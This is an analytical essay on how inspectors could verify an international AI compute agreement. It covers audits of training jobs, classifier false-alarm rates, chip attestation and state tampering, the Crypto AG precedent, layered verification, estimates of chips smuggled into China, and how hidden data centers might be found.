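| Data lineage (where data came from and which jobs used it) | A dataset made for one project turns up in another project's training runs | Good datasets are expensive to make |
| Common users | The same few people or agents start jobs for several unrelated teams | Specialists help many teams |
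| Results passed on | One job's output determines the settings of a job in a different project | Many companies use shared tuning software |
| Spending | A small testing team uses as much computing as a research group | Some tests are expensive |

Spending is probably the easiest of these to check. If five people supposedly testing a product spent $200,000 a day on computing, that would match the spending of 83 OpenAI researchers at the median of $2,400 a day each, and an inspector could reasonably ask why. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends similar checks on organizations suspected of hiding computing purchases, with audits modeled on anti-money-laundering enforcement.

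Random sampling makes it hard to review related jobs together. Suppose that 1,000 of a million jobs belong to one split project. If auditors draw 300 jobs at random, they have a 26% chance of drawing at least one of the 1,000, and only a 4% chance of drawing two or more. A single piece looks innocent, so the auditors would nearly always miss the project.

They could avoid this problem by following the links from every job they draw, suspicious or not, to the jobs that supplied its inputs and the jobs that used its results. At 300 draws a day, they would have a 95% chance of reaching the project within ten days, if the links existed. Alternatively, the host party could keep an index of all its jobs, listing the user, code version, inputs and outputs of each. Software would search the whole index for suspicious links, and random audits would check that the entries were true. The manifest in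 the working draft could be expanded into such an index.

But an index like that would show a rival what a company is researching and how the work fits together, so the search would have to run inside the sealed auditing environment and report only the links that needed explaining. The search would also depend partly on the host party's honesty. Data passed between jobs in the same pod never crosses a tap, so inspectors would have to rely on the host party's own records of it.

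### A thousand false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a data center runs a million jobs, of which 100 are prohibited. If a classifier catches 90% of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted ones, it raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are for actual violations.

Actual classifiers may do much worse. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught 98.9% of training runs in ordinary testing but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If a million jobs included 100 secret training runs, those rates would give about 99 true alerts and 30,600 false ones. A regulator could adjust the software's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training runs.

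The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a job. If every request to the working draft's reference fleet counted as a job, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 17 million false alarms a day. Sampling reduces the burden, but according to the draft, inspectors would still screen millions of workloads a day. Grouping requests into whole projects before judging them would help more and give the classifier more context.

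The 90% in the example assumes that prohibited jobs look at least slightly different from permitted ones. That may be true of relabeled experiments, but if the pieces of a well-split project look like permitted jobs, the classifier will flag them about as often as it flags innocent work. At a rate of 0.1%, a project of 100 jobs would set off an average of 0.1 alerts, and any alert would look like a false one.

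### What the second review has to do

An alert that is 92% likely to be wrong is not enough evidence to accuse a government of breaking an agreement. A second review has to remove nearly all the false alerts while keeping most of the true ones. The table continues the example, assuming that the second review confirms 90% of the true alerts.

| Stage | Prohibited jobs | Permitted jobs |
|---|---|---|
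| All jobs | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first review | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Confirmed, if the second review wrongly confirms 10% of false alerts | 81 | about 100 |
| Confirmed, if it wrongly confirms 1% | 81 | about 10 |

With a 10% error rate, more than half of the confirmed cases are still innocent. At 1%, about eight in nine are prohibited jobs, which is enough to justify a formal question to the host party, though probably not a public accusation. By this point, 19 of the 100 prohibited jobs have escaped detection, which matters less if they belong to the same project as some of the 81 that were caught.

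These figures also depend on the two reviews making unrelated mistakes. If the second reviewer is another AI model reading the same transcript, whatever misled the first may mislead the second too. The second review should therefore use different evidence. If a prompt caused the alert, reviewers could examine the code, the registered plan and the jobs run before and after it.

They could also check whether the work led to a product. Scher suggests comparing an organization's records with things that outsiders can verify, such as product releases. If a company spends a year "testing" a product but never releases or changes one, they would have reason to question what the work was for. This check is slow, but falsely labeling the work doesn't help a company pass it.

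People would probably have to handle the hardest cases. At half a day per alert, the 1,090 alerts in the example would take 545 working days. If a million jobs ran every day, the inspecting party would need 545 reviewers for this one data center, so AI would have to settle most alerts and pass people only the few it couldn't resolve. Scher also proposes stationing full-time auditors inside the most important organizations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who knows the teams could often clear up a false alert by asking someone.

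Every follow-up exposes more of the host party's work, and about 1,000 of the 1,090 follow-ups would concern innocent jobs. An honest host party might reasonably suspect that its rival was raising alerts to learn its secrets. Seferis and Fist accept a high rate of false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so there would be few inspections. That reasoning doesn't apply to a million small jobs.

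### Doubts about inference-only chips

A stricter rule would avoid many of these judgments. If the agreement allowed certain chips only to run approved models, any training on them would be a violation, whatever its purpose, and inspectors could check for it using power measurements and re-execution.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* expressed doubt that such a rule would slow training much. Its author thought existing prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective, particularly against reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. Much of that process is itself inference. To be confident, the author wanted at least one much stricter check, such as proof that declared work accounted for more than 95% of the computing, and knew of no prototype that strict. In a later note, after further thought and conversations,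 the author concluded that such checks could feasibly be developed on short notice and expected some prototypes within months.

Stricter checks would make the rule more useful against secret training, but they wouldn't stop an approved model from doing restricted research, since an agent does research by running inference.

The working draft generally answers doubts of this kind by arguing that a covert violator has to stay hidden in every sample. Kimpson and colleagues' simulation gives this some support, since a disguise that usually worked for five minutes usually failed over a day. But repeated checks also produce more false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate per check, five-minute checks would flag an honest data center about three times a day, so a day-long test has to apply a stricter standard.

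The reply also works best if each sample carries an independent chance of catching the cheater. A false label that fools a classifier once may fool it every time, and the draft acknowledges that a state could rehearse in secret on a copy of the equipment. Inspectors can respond by changing their software without notice and rescreening old records. The reply is much weaker against a project split across separate jobs, because an auditor can sample one of those jobs, check it thoroughly and correctly find nothing wrong.

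## Compromised chips, firmware and monitoring equipment

Inspectors can't reliably judge what a job was for if the record of it is false. A compromised chip might sign reports about software it isn't running, or a compromised network tap might omit some of the traffic. The host party could then do prohibited work at a monitored site while inspectors reviewed a log of different work.

### How a chip attests to its software

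Many data-center chips can already produce signed evidence of the software they are running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip at the factory and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Software can have the chip sign a message with this key, but nobody should be able to read the key.

When the chip starts up, a feature called secure boot lets it load only firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) that has been approved, usually by the manufacturer. The chip also measures the firmware by computing its hash, and then measures the software that loads next. To find out what the chip is running, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip puts this number and the measurements in a report, which it signs with its secret key. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate, uses the random number to confirm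 that the report is new, and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.

For attested logging, the approved firmware would also record each job. Baker and colleagues describe signed records that link a trained model to the code and data that produced it, and say that developers have already built a limited version. These records would give inspectors their most direct view of a chip's work, whereas methods that use outside devices have to infer what the chip did.

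The reports are reliable only if every part of this chain is secure. Anyone who extracted the secret key could sign false reports on any machine and, as Scher and Thiergart note, make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Malicious firmware might report the measurements of the approved version, because firmware takes part in its own measurement. If the manufacturer is dishonest, its certificate proves very little.

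A report also covers only one moment, so inspectors need evidence that the approved firmware stayed in place afterward. Baker and colleagues suggest making secure boot impossible to switch off, adding a counter that records any time the chip runs without approved firmware, or requesting reports at random times.

### Who could interfere

| Party | What it could alter | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
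| Chip designer | The circuits, or the keys used to approve firmware | Differences between the published design and the finished chip |
| Factory | The chip's physical layout, or the secret keys put into it | Paperwork for layout changes, or scans of sample chips |
| Shipper or assembler | The parts inside a server | Broken seals or gaps in the delivery records |
| Data-center operator | Firmware, wiring or installed devices | Camera footage, or a surprise inspection |
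| Supplier of the monitoring device | What the device records, or what it secretly sends out | A different result from another supplier's device |

Secretly altering a chip at the factory would be difficult. Someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's layout, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Secrecy would be easier if the company were cooperating with its government, which could choose the people involved and tell them to keep quiet.

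Harack and colleagues suggest checking hardware at choke points such as chip factories, keeping custody records for it, and inspecting everything a data center installs. They also warn that new monitoring hardware can introduce vulnerabilities.

Today's chips don't have a good security record. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies. In 2025, security researchers showed that physical possession of a server can be enough to defeat commercial attestation. Security can improve, and iPhones are much harder to break into than they were in the early 2010s. But manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost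 $120 billion.

### Why a state is harder to stop than a criminal

A host government can tamper with a server more easily than a criminal, who has to get into the building, work quickly and leave before anyone notices. The government can let its engineers in and give them months to study the server. It can also order the operator and any chip designer under its laws to help.

Commercial attestation mostly protects a customer who trusts the chip's manufacturer but doesn't fully trust the company renting out the server. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the designer, manufacturer, operator and user may all be working together. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually plan for.

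How much an inspector can trust a chip also depends on who designed it and who has had access to it. American inspectors in a Chinese data center might trust the design of Nvidia's chips, but China would have had plenty of time to tamper with them. If the chips were Huawei's, the inspectors couldn't rely on the design either. Chinese inspectors would have both problems with Nvidia's chips in an American data center.

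A government can also practice on copies of the monitoring equipment until an attack works reliably. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer of defense at once, each time it cheated. If it switched off a tap, inspectors would notice the missing hashes, so it would have to replace them with false ones that would pass later audits.

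Like the rescreening of old records, this deters a long deception better than a short one. Inspectors can make rehearsal less useful by keeping some of their tests secret, since the host party could then rehearse only against the defenses it knew about. Baker and colleagues suggest combining these secret tests with public review of the rest.

### The Crypto AG case

Governments have secretly controlled a trusted supplier of security equipment before. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, the two agencies began rigging the machines in 1970 so they could read customers' messages.

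Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, reconstructed the operation for *The Washington Post* from a classified CIA history and a parallel German account. The CIA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) influenced Crypto's hiring, technology and sales targets, and sabotaged its encryption methods. At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA continued until 2018.

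Crypto AG's customers had plenty of warnings. Documents released in the 1970s showed incriminating letters between the company's founder and an NSA official, and in 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they were suspicious of them. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) said that the rigging had been known for a long time and that only the documents were new. Yet more than a dozen countries were still using Crypto's products in 2020.

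The salesman whom Iran arrested didn't know that his machines were rigged, so he couldn't have revealed it even by answering every question honestly. Switzerland's neutrality didn't protect customers either. According to Miller, the documents indicate that Swiss officials must have known about the company's ties to the spy agencies for decades. Audits in which a third party supplies one of the sets of machines face the same risk, because a company in a neutral country may secretly work for one of the rivals.

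Crypto's owners wanted to steal secrets, and a host party would fear that a monitoring device from its rival was designed to do the same. The inspecting party would fear instead that the host party controlled the supplier and had arranged for the device to miss things. Both therefore have a reason to reject a sealed device from a single company. Crypto's customers mostly had to take the company's word that its machines were secure, but parties to an AI agreement could insist on comparing several devices.

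### Comparing devices that nobody fully trusts

Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics for nuclear inspections that rival states could both trust. According to the working draft, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of chip verification techniques, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

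Both designs therefore avoid relying on any processor that both parties would have to trust. On the link out of a pod, the inspecting party could install several taps from different supply chains that all receive the same signal. Every working tap should compute the same hash, so the hashes from a faulty or altered tap would not match the others. To go unnoticed, the host party would have to alter all the taps in the same way. This protection is weaker than it looks if the suppliers buy a key component from the same factory.

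The taps are also harder to attack because they are simple. The working draft proposes circuits with a fixed function and ideally no software, so that nobody can reprogram them remotely. Such a tap can't be updated when the rules change, but it doesn't have to be, because the rules are applied only later, in the auditing environment.

A tap that only copies traffic also lets a sender hide information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their format. Cankaya and colleagues would add a gateway that retransmits everything, evens out the timing and fills the unused parts with random numbers. Both parties help generate these numbers, so neither can choose them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data center over its link to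 the outside world. Because it covers only that link, it can't directly prevent the work itself.

The results could also leave by radio, through the power lines or by some other physical route. According to the working draft, it is realistic to hold such leaks below some number of kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, so the limit protects large models very well. It gives almost no protection to ideas, because a 20-kilobyte description of a new training method could be sent in less than three minutes.

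### Opening the devices and guarding the room

Inspectors could remove some devices at random, without notice, and take them apart in a laboratory. For a chip, this means stripping away as many as 100 layers and scanning each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the process by examining different layers on different copies of the chip, or by scanning only the part that handles security.

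Even a careful scan can miss a malicious change to a chip. According to the working draft, researchers have demonstrated one that adds no circuits, leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope. Simpler parts are easier to check. For example, the splitter that gives both parties the same signal can be just two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

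Teardowns can also miss every altered device. Suppose a data center has 1,000 taps, each covering a pod of 200 chips, and the host party has altered five of them. If inspectors open 100 taps at random, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one altered tap. If the host party has altered only one, the chance is 10%. That one tap still covers more than 12 times as many chips as the draft agreement would let anyone own unregistered. Comparing hashes checks every tap continuously, so teardowns are most useful for finding changes that affect all the taps on a link.

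Guards and cameras make tampering harder. The working draft proposes continuous monitoring of who enters the data center, which devices they touch and how the taps are wired, with sensors to check for unusual radio or sound signals. Inspectors would occasionally check the splitters, other sensors and any seals. But even after an inspection, neither party would trust a chip that its own country hadn't made. According to the draft, seals are a useful extra, but it is doubtful that anyone can soon make equipment fully tamper-evident against a capable state without guarding it.

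Scher and Thiergart likewise emphasize that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Guards are available now, while secure chips may take years to develop. But guards need access to sensitive buildings, and someone can bribe or threaten them. The working draft suggests teams of people with diverse backgrounds who also watch each other.

### Re-running jobs on other hardware

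Re-running a job on the inspecting party's own hardware should expose a false result from a compromised chip. This works less well if both chips are the same model from the same supplier, because they may share the same hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host party convert its code to run on different hardware. Inspectors could also imitate the original chip in software, but one of their interviewees put the overhead at around 10,000 times. At that rate, one second of a chip's work would take nearly three hours to check.

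Re-execution can't reveal a job that a compromised tap left out of the log. Inspectors would have to look for signs that the chips had done more work than the log shows, such as unexplained power use or permitted jobs that ran slower than expected. These measurements are imprecise, so a small secret job could fall within the margin of error.

The working draft also describes memory tests, in which inspectors would fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine using some of its memory for a secret job couldn't store all the data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere should take measurably longer. Filling the main memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, so inspectors couldn't do this constantly. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from its neighbor's over a network.

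### Six layers with shared weaknesses

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification because no single check is good enough. They describe the layers as largely independent, and a complete version of any one could in principle verify an agreement alone.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | What the layer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and model behind each job | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key |
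| Network taps | The data that machines exchanged | Honest taps, physical security and trusted machines for analysis |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Roughly how much computing took place | Honest sensors, physical security and trusted machines for re-running jobs |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees decide to report | Employees who know about the violation and will come forward |
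| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal, perhaps by accident | Employees who know about the violation and can't hide it |
| National intelligence activities | What spies, hacking and intercepted messages uncover | Access to the right people or communications |

The six layers are only partly independent. Taps and sensors would probably send their data to the same trusted machines, so a successful attack on those machines could defeat both, or all three technical layers if the chips' own logs go there too. Poor physical security would also weaken all three. A state could make whistleblowers, interviews and spying less effective by running the project with a small, carefully chosen group and watching its members closely. It could also use AI agents to replace some of the people who might have talked.

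Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it about once in 64 attempts. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three personnel layers, all six would miss it once in four attempts. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and nobody can estimate it well until experts have tried hard to defeat the equipment.

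The best combination is therefore one technical layer and one personnel layer, because they have the least in common. Rigging a chip or a tap takes engineers, any of whom might later talk. A second technical layer helps most if it has its own suppliers and analysis machines.

An early agreement might not have this combination. Baker and colleagues think that states could set up the personnel layers fairly quickly, but that a violator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had solved a long list of problems. Until then, an agreement would rely mostly on the personnel layers, which a small, disciplined project could defeat together.

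### Telling a fault from cheating

More monitoring equipment means more chances for something to break. When a hash doesn't match or a re-run gives the wrong answer, the cause might be tampering, a software bug, an error in the host party's records or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. Excusing every failure would make cheating easier, but the working draft warns that the agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as a violation. The draft cites the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons as an example of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

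Random memory errors should be rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that found roughly one to thirty errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If each AI chip counts as one device, a fleet of 200,000 would have roughly one to thirty errors every seven months or so, and few of them would fall in the records that auditors sampled. AI chips may be less reliable than the devices in those studies, but a host party that blamed random errors for a failed audit every week would still not be very believable.

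The pattern of failures can help inspectors tell tampering from accidental faults. A stray particle affects one result, and the error disappears when the same chip repeats the job. A software bug should recur wherever the same version runs, including in jobs that nobody has reason to hide. Failures that keep occurring in one pod, on devices serviced by the same few technicians, are more suspicious. Inspectors can check this only if the host party preserves the equipment, so the agreement should forbid repairing or replacing a suspect device before inspectors have examined it.

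Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses. The inspecting party would first ask for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could sample more records and send more inspectors to the suspicious site. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility remeasure its whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. Next, inspectors would get more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, eventually including access to the host party's code. In an extreme case, the inspecting party could demand that the host party switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty without waiting for certainty, so that a state couldn't hide a large violation among many ambiguous small ones.

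The cost of a pause depends on how many chips it idles. At $2 per chip per hour, idling a fleet of 200,000 chips would cost $9.6 million a day, while idling one pod of 200 would cost $9,600. An agreement could reasonably let inspectors pause a single pod on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to pause a whole data center.

In the auditing environment, the separate sets of machines have to agree before any result leaves the room. The host party's set could therefore block a damaging verdict by disagreeing with it, but this would trigger an investigation. The inspecting party's machines could also cause disagreements, either to make the host party look guilty or to leak information, since each deliberate fault can carry one bit out of the room. The working draft therefore proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

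A similar limit could apply to unexplained failures in the host party's equipment. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make failure to cooperate a violation in itself. Negotiators could extend this to require a host party with too many unexplained failures to accept more inspections or switch off the affected pods, even if nobody could prove that it had cheated. An honest host party would have a good reason to keep its equipment reliable, and a dishonest one would gain less from claiming that its equipment had broken. The parties would need to set the limit before the first serious failure, while neither knew which of them it would hurt.

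## Undeclared chips and hidden data centers

Monitoring equipment covers only the chips that the host party has declared. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to trace sales, count hardware and search for hidden data centers.

A small share of the world's chips is enough to break the limits. In one year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times the draft agreement's limit for a training run. The world has about 20 million advanced AI chips, so 10,000 is 0.05% of the total. An inspecting party that accounted for 99.9% of all chips would still be missing about 20,000.

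### Chips set aside before an agreement

A state that expects to sign an agreement can start hiding chips before it signs, when doing so breaks no rule. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct who owned which chips from old sales records.

Those records are fairly good. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use public data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

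The limit is only as reliable as the ownership records. A company that bought 100,000 chips might no longer have all of them, and it could help its government by writing some off as broken or obsolete. Tom's Hardware pointed out that data centers would soon replace many of their H100s with newer chips, creating a large supply of used ones. It knew of no evidence that Chinese companies had tried to acquire them. An agreement could require owners to prove that they had destroyed a chip before removing it from their declared stock.

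Even national totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and tries to answer it by counting every chip China could have obtained and by working out how many its AI models would need. If inspectors don't know a country's total to within a few hundred thousand chips, its declaration could be off by that much without their noticing. China would have the same problem checking an American declaration.

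Hidden chips wear out, so a stock that nobody can replenish should shrink. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team behind the draft agreement expects this to help, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly it would happen. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reports that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 50,000 hours of a chip's operation. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every five hours. Many failures need only a repair, but the project would need technicians and spare parts for as long as it ran, and either could reveal it.

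### What smuggling to China shows

The best evidence on how many chips can go missing comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

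Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with the chips alleged in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, using a central assumption that investigators detect about 25% of smuggled chips. This gave 530,000 H100-equivalents.

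Epoch's other method started from the market inside China, where selling these chips isn't illegal and dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave 700,000 chips. Epoch's final estimate combined the two methods, with more weight on the one based on allegations.

Both methods depend on weak inputs. The 25% detection rate is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch thinks the real rate could be from 10% to 80%. In addition, about 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in hardware, though the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According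 to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these data unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch's number is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest, most powerful chips. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears,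 because ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS estimate and Epoch's market calculation also draws on it.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is about the size one would expect from a major smuggling route, but it isn't proof of smuggling, because countries often classify the same goods differently. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

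Investigators can also find very small purchases if the buyers keep public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. A covert project would presumably not publish its purchases.

Nvidia has disputed that this is happening on a large scale. In July 2025 it told the *Financial Times* that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. That seems inconsistent with the cases on Epoch's list, which include a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

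The smuggling record is an imperfect guide to how many hidden chips would be found under an agreement. Dealers have to attract customers, which is how journalists found them. A government hiding its own chips wouldn't advertise, so investigators would probably detect a smaller share of them. But under an agreement, inspectors could visit sites in the destination country and count the chips, which American officials have little power to do in China today.

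### Unreported factory output and gaming chips

Building a secret factory for advanced AI chips isn't realistic at present. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines the factories need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip, and that governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed.

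A known factory could still make more chips than it reported. The most obvious way to hide the extra chips would be to record them as defective, because every factory scraps some. A factory that made five million chips a year and falsely recorded 1% as scrap would hide 50,000. Inspectors could count parts at each stage of production, film the work and watch workers destroy the rejects. They could also compare the factory's reported output with the memory it bought, since a chip without memory is little use for AI.

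These checks would be harder to trust in China's domestic chip industry, where the designer, the factory and some of the suppliers answer to the same government. The draft agreement would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. If algorithms improved enough, a cheater could make do with older kinds of chip from a less advanced factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even then the factory would be easier to find than a hidden data center.

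Gaming computers are already widespread, and their graphics chips do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, though less efficiently. No one proposes to register every gaming computer. The same member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team thinks a cheater could buy many of these chips and adapt them, but that investigators would very likely notice. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, so their conclusions about tracking apply only to chips made for AI.

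### How many chips might escape

The same team member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft agreement, while stressing that nobody knows.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more detailed estimate for Plan A, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China trace nearly all existing chips and move them into data centers that both can audit. The group estimates an 80% chance that the share of the world's AI computing power a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hold without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is between 0.1% and 1.4%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, summarizes the result as 98.5% of chips found and 1.5% missing.

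The estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of today's 20 million chips is 20,000 to 280,000, well within the guess for the draft agreement. The same share of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario has in the world at the start of 2029 is 200,000 to 2.8 million, which looks much worse. Most of the apparent disagreement is about how many chips the world will have built before an agreement starts. If the share that a state can hide stays about the same, every year of delay leaves more hidden chips.

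The AI Futures Project's standard of "unambiguous" evidence is also demanding, so the United States might strongly suspect a covert project long before it could prove one. And the estimate assumes that the American government carries out its part of the plan well.

Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up 3% of world computing power, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because most smuggled chips are hidden from American customs officers rather than from everyone. Many presumably run in ordinary commercial data centers, where inspectors with access to China would find them.

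How much the hidden chips matter depends on what happens to the declared ones. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and give its owner a decisive advantage. In Plan A, declared projects keep advancing, so a covert project has to catch up with rivals that are still improving. The declared projects advance mostly by using more chips rather than better algorithms, because a covert project could copy a leaked algorithm but not a data center.

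The draft agreement would instead halt declared AI at roughly its current level, so a covert project would be the only one still advancing. Plan A assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform the draft's prohibited 10^24 operations in about 34 minutes.

### Sales records, registries and location checks

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because chips come from a few factories and a data center can be almost anywhere. Several medium-sized sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, may be able to train a large model together, so finding only the biggest data centers isn't enough.

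Inspectors could start accounting for chips without any new technology. Manufacturers would hand over their customer lists, and each customer would have to show inspectors its chips or explain where they went. Inspectors would count the chips, enter each one in a registry and install cameras. From then on, the owner would have to report any sale, move or disposal.

The customer list identifies only the first buyer. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* finds that checking a buyer's corporate records works well before a sale but not for ongoing monitoring. An innocent-looking company can pass the check and resell the chips a month later.

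Inspection visits aren't foolproof either. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen described smugglers who deceived inspectors sent to check that exported chips were still in place. Inspectors should therefore check more than paperwork and labels, for example by having a chip sign a message with its secret key on the spot.

The same key could allow remote checks between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

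d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. A reply in 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Real networks are slower than light, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. The method can often show which country or region a chip is in, but not which building. An extracted key would defeat this check too.

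Inspectors would also learn from chips that stopped replying. A single chip might have broken, but if 5,000 stopped in the same month, the owner would have to explain why. A stricter version, called offline licensing, would make chips stop working unless the authorities regularly renewed their licenses, so a stolen chip would soon be useless. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that current chips don't have these features, and that many can't be given them through an update. Remote checks would therefore miss for years some of the chips that a state could most easily have set aside.

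Registries track individual chips, so they can work for clusters of any size. But a small error rate matters more as the limit gets lower. Losing track of 0.1% of the world's chips, or 20,000 chips, would be tolerable if a violation took a million of them. Under the draft agreement, a cluster of 16 chips is just small enough to stay unregistered, and the missing chips could fill 1,250 of these.

### Looking for the building

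If a chip is missing from the records, inspectors can still look for the place where it runs. AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the building must remove. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures and extends their ratio of about one kilowatt per H100 to the largest and smallest sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks similar |
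|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Few sites other than the largest data centers and factories |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Hundreds of data centers, cryptocurrency mines and some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of medium-sized businesses |
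| 16 | 16 kW | Almost nothing | Small shops and large houses |

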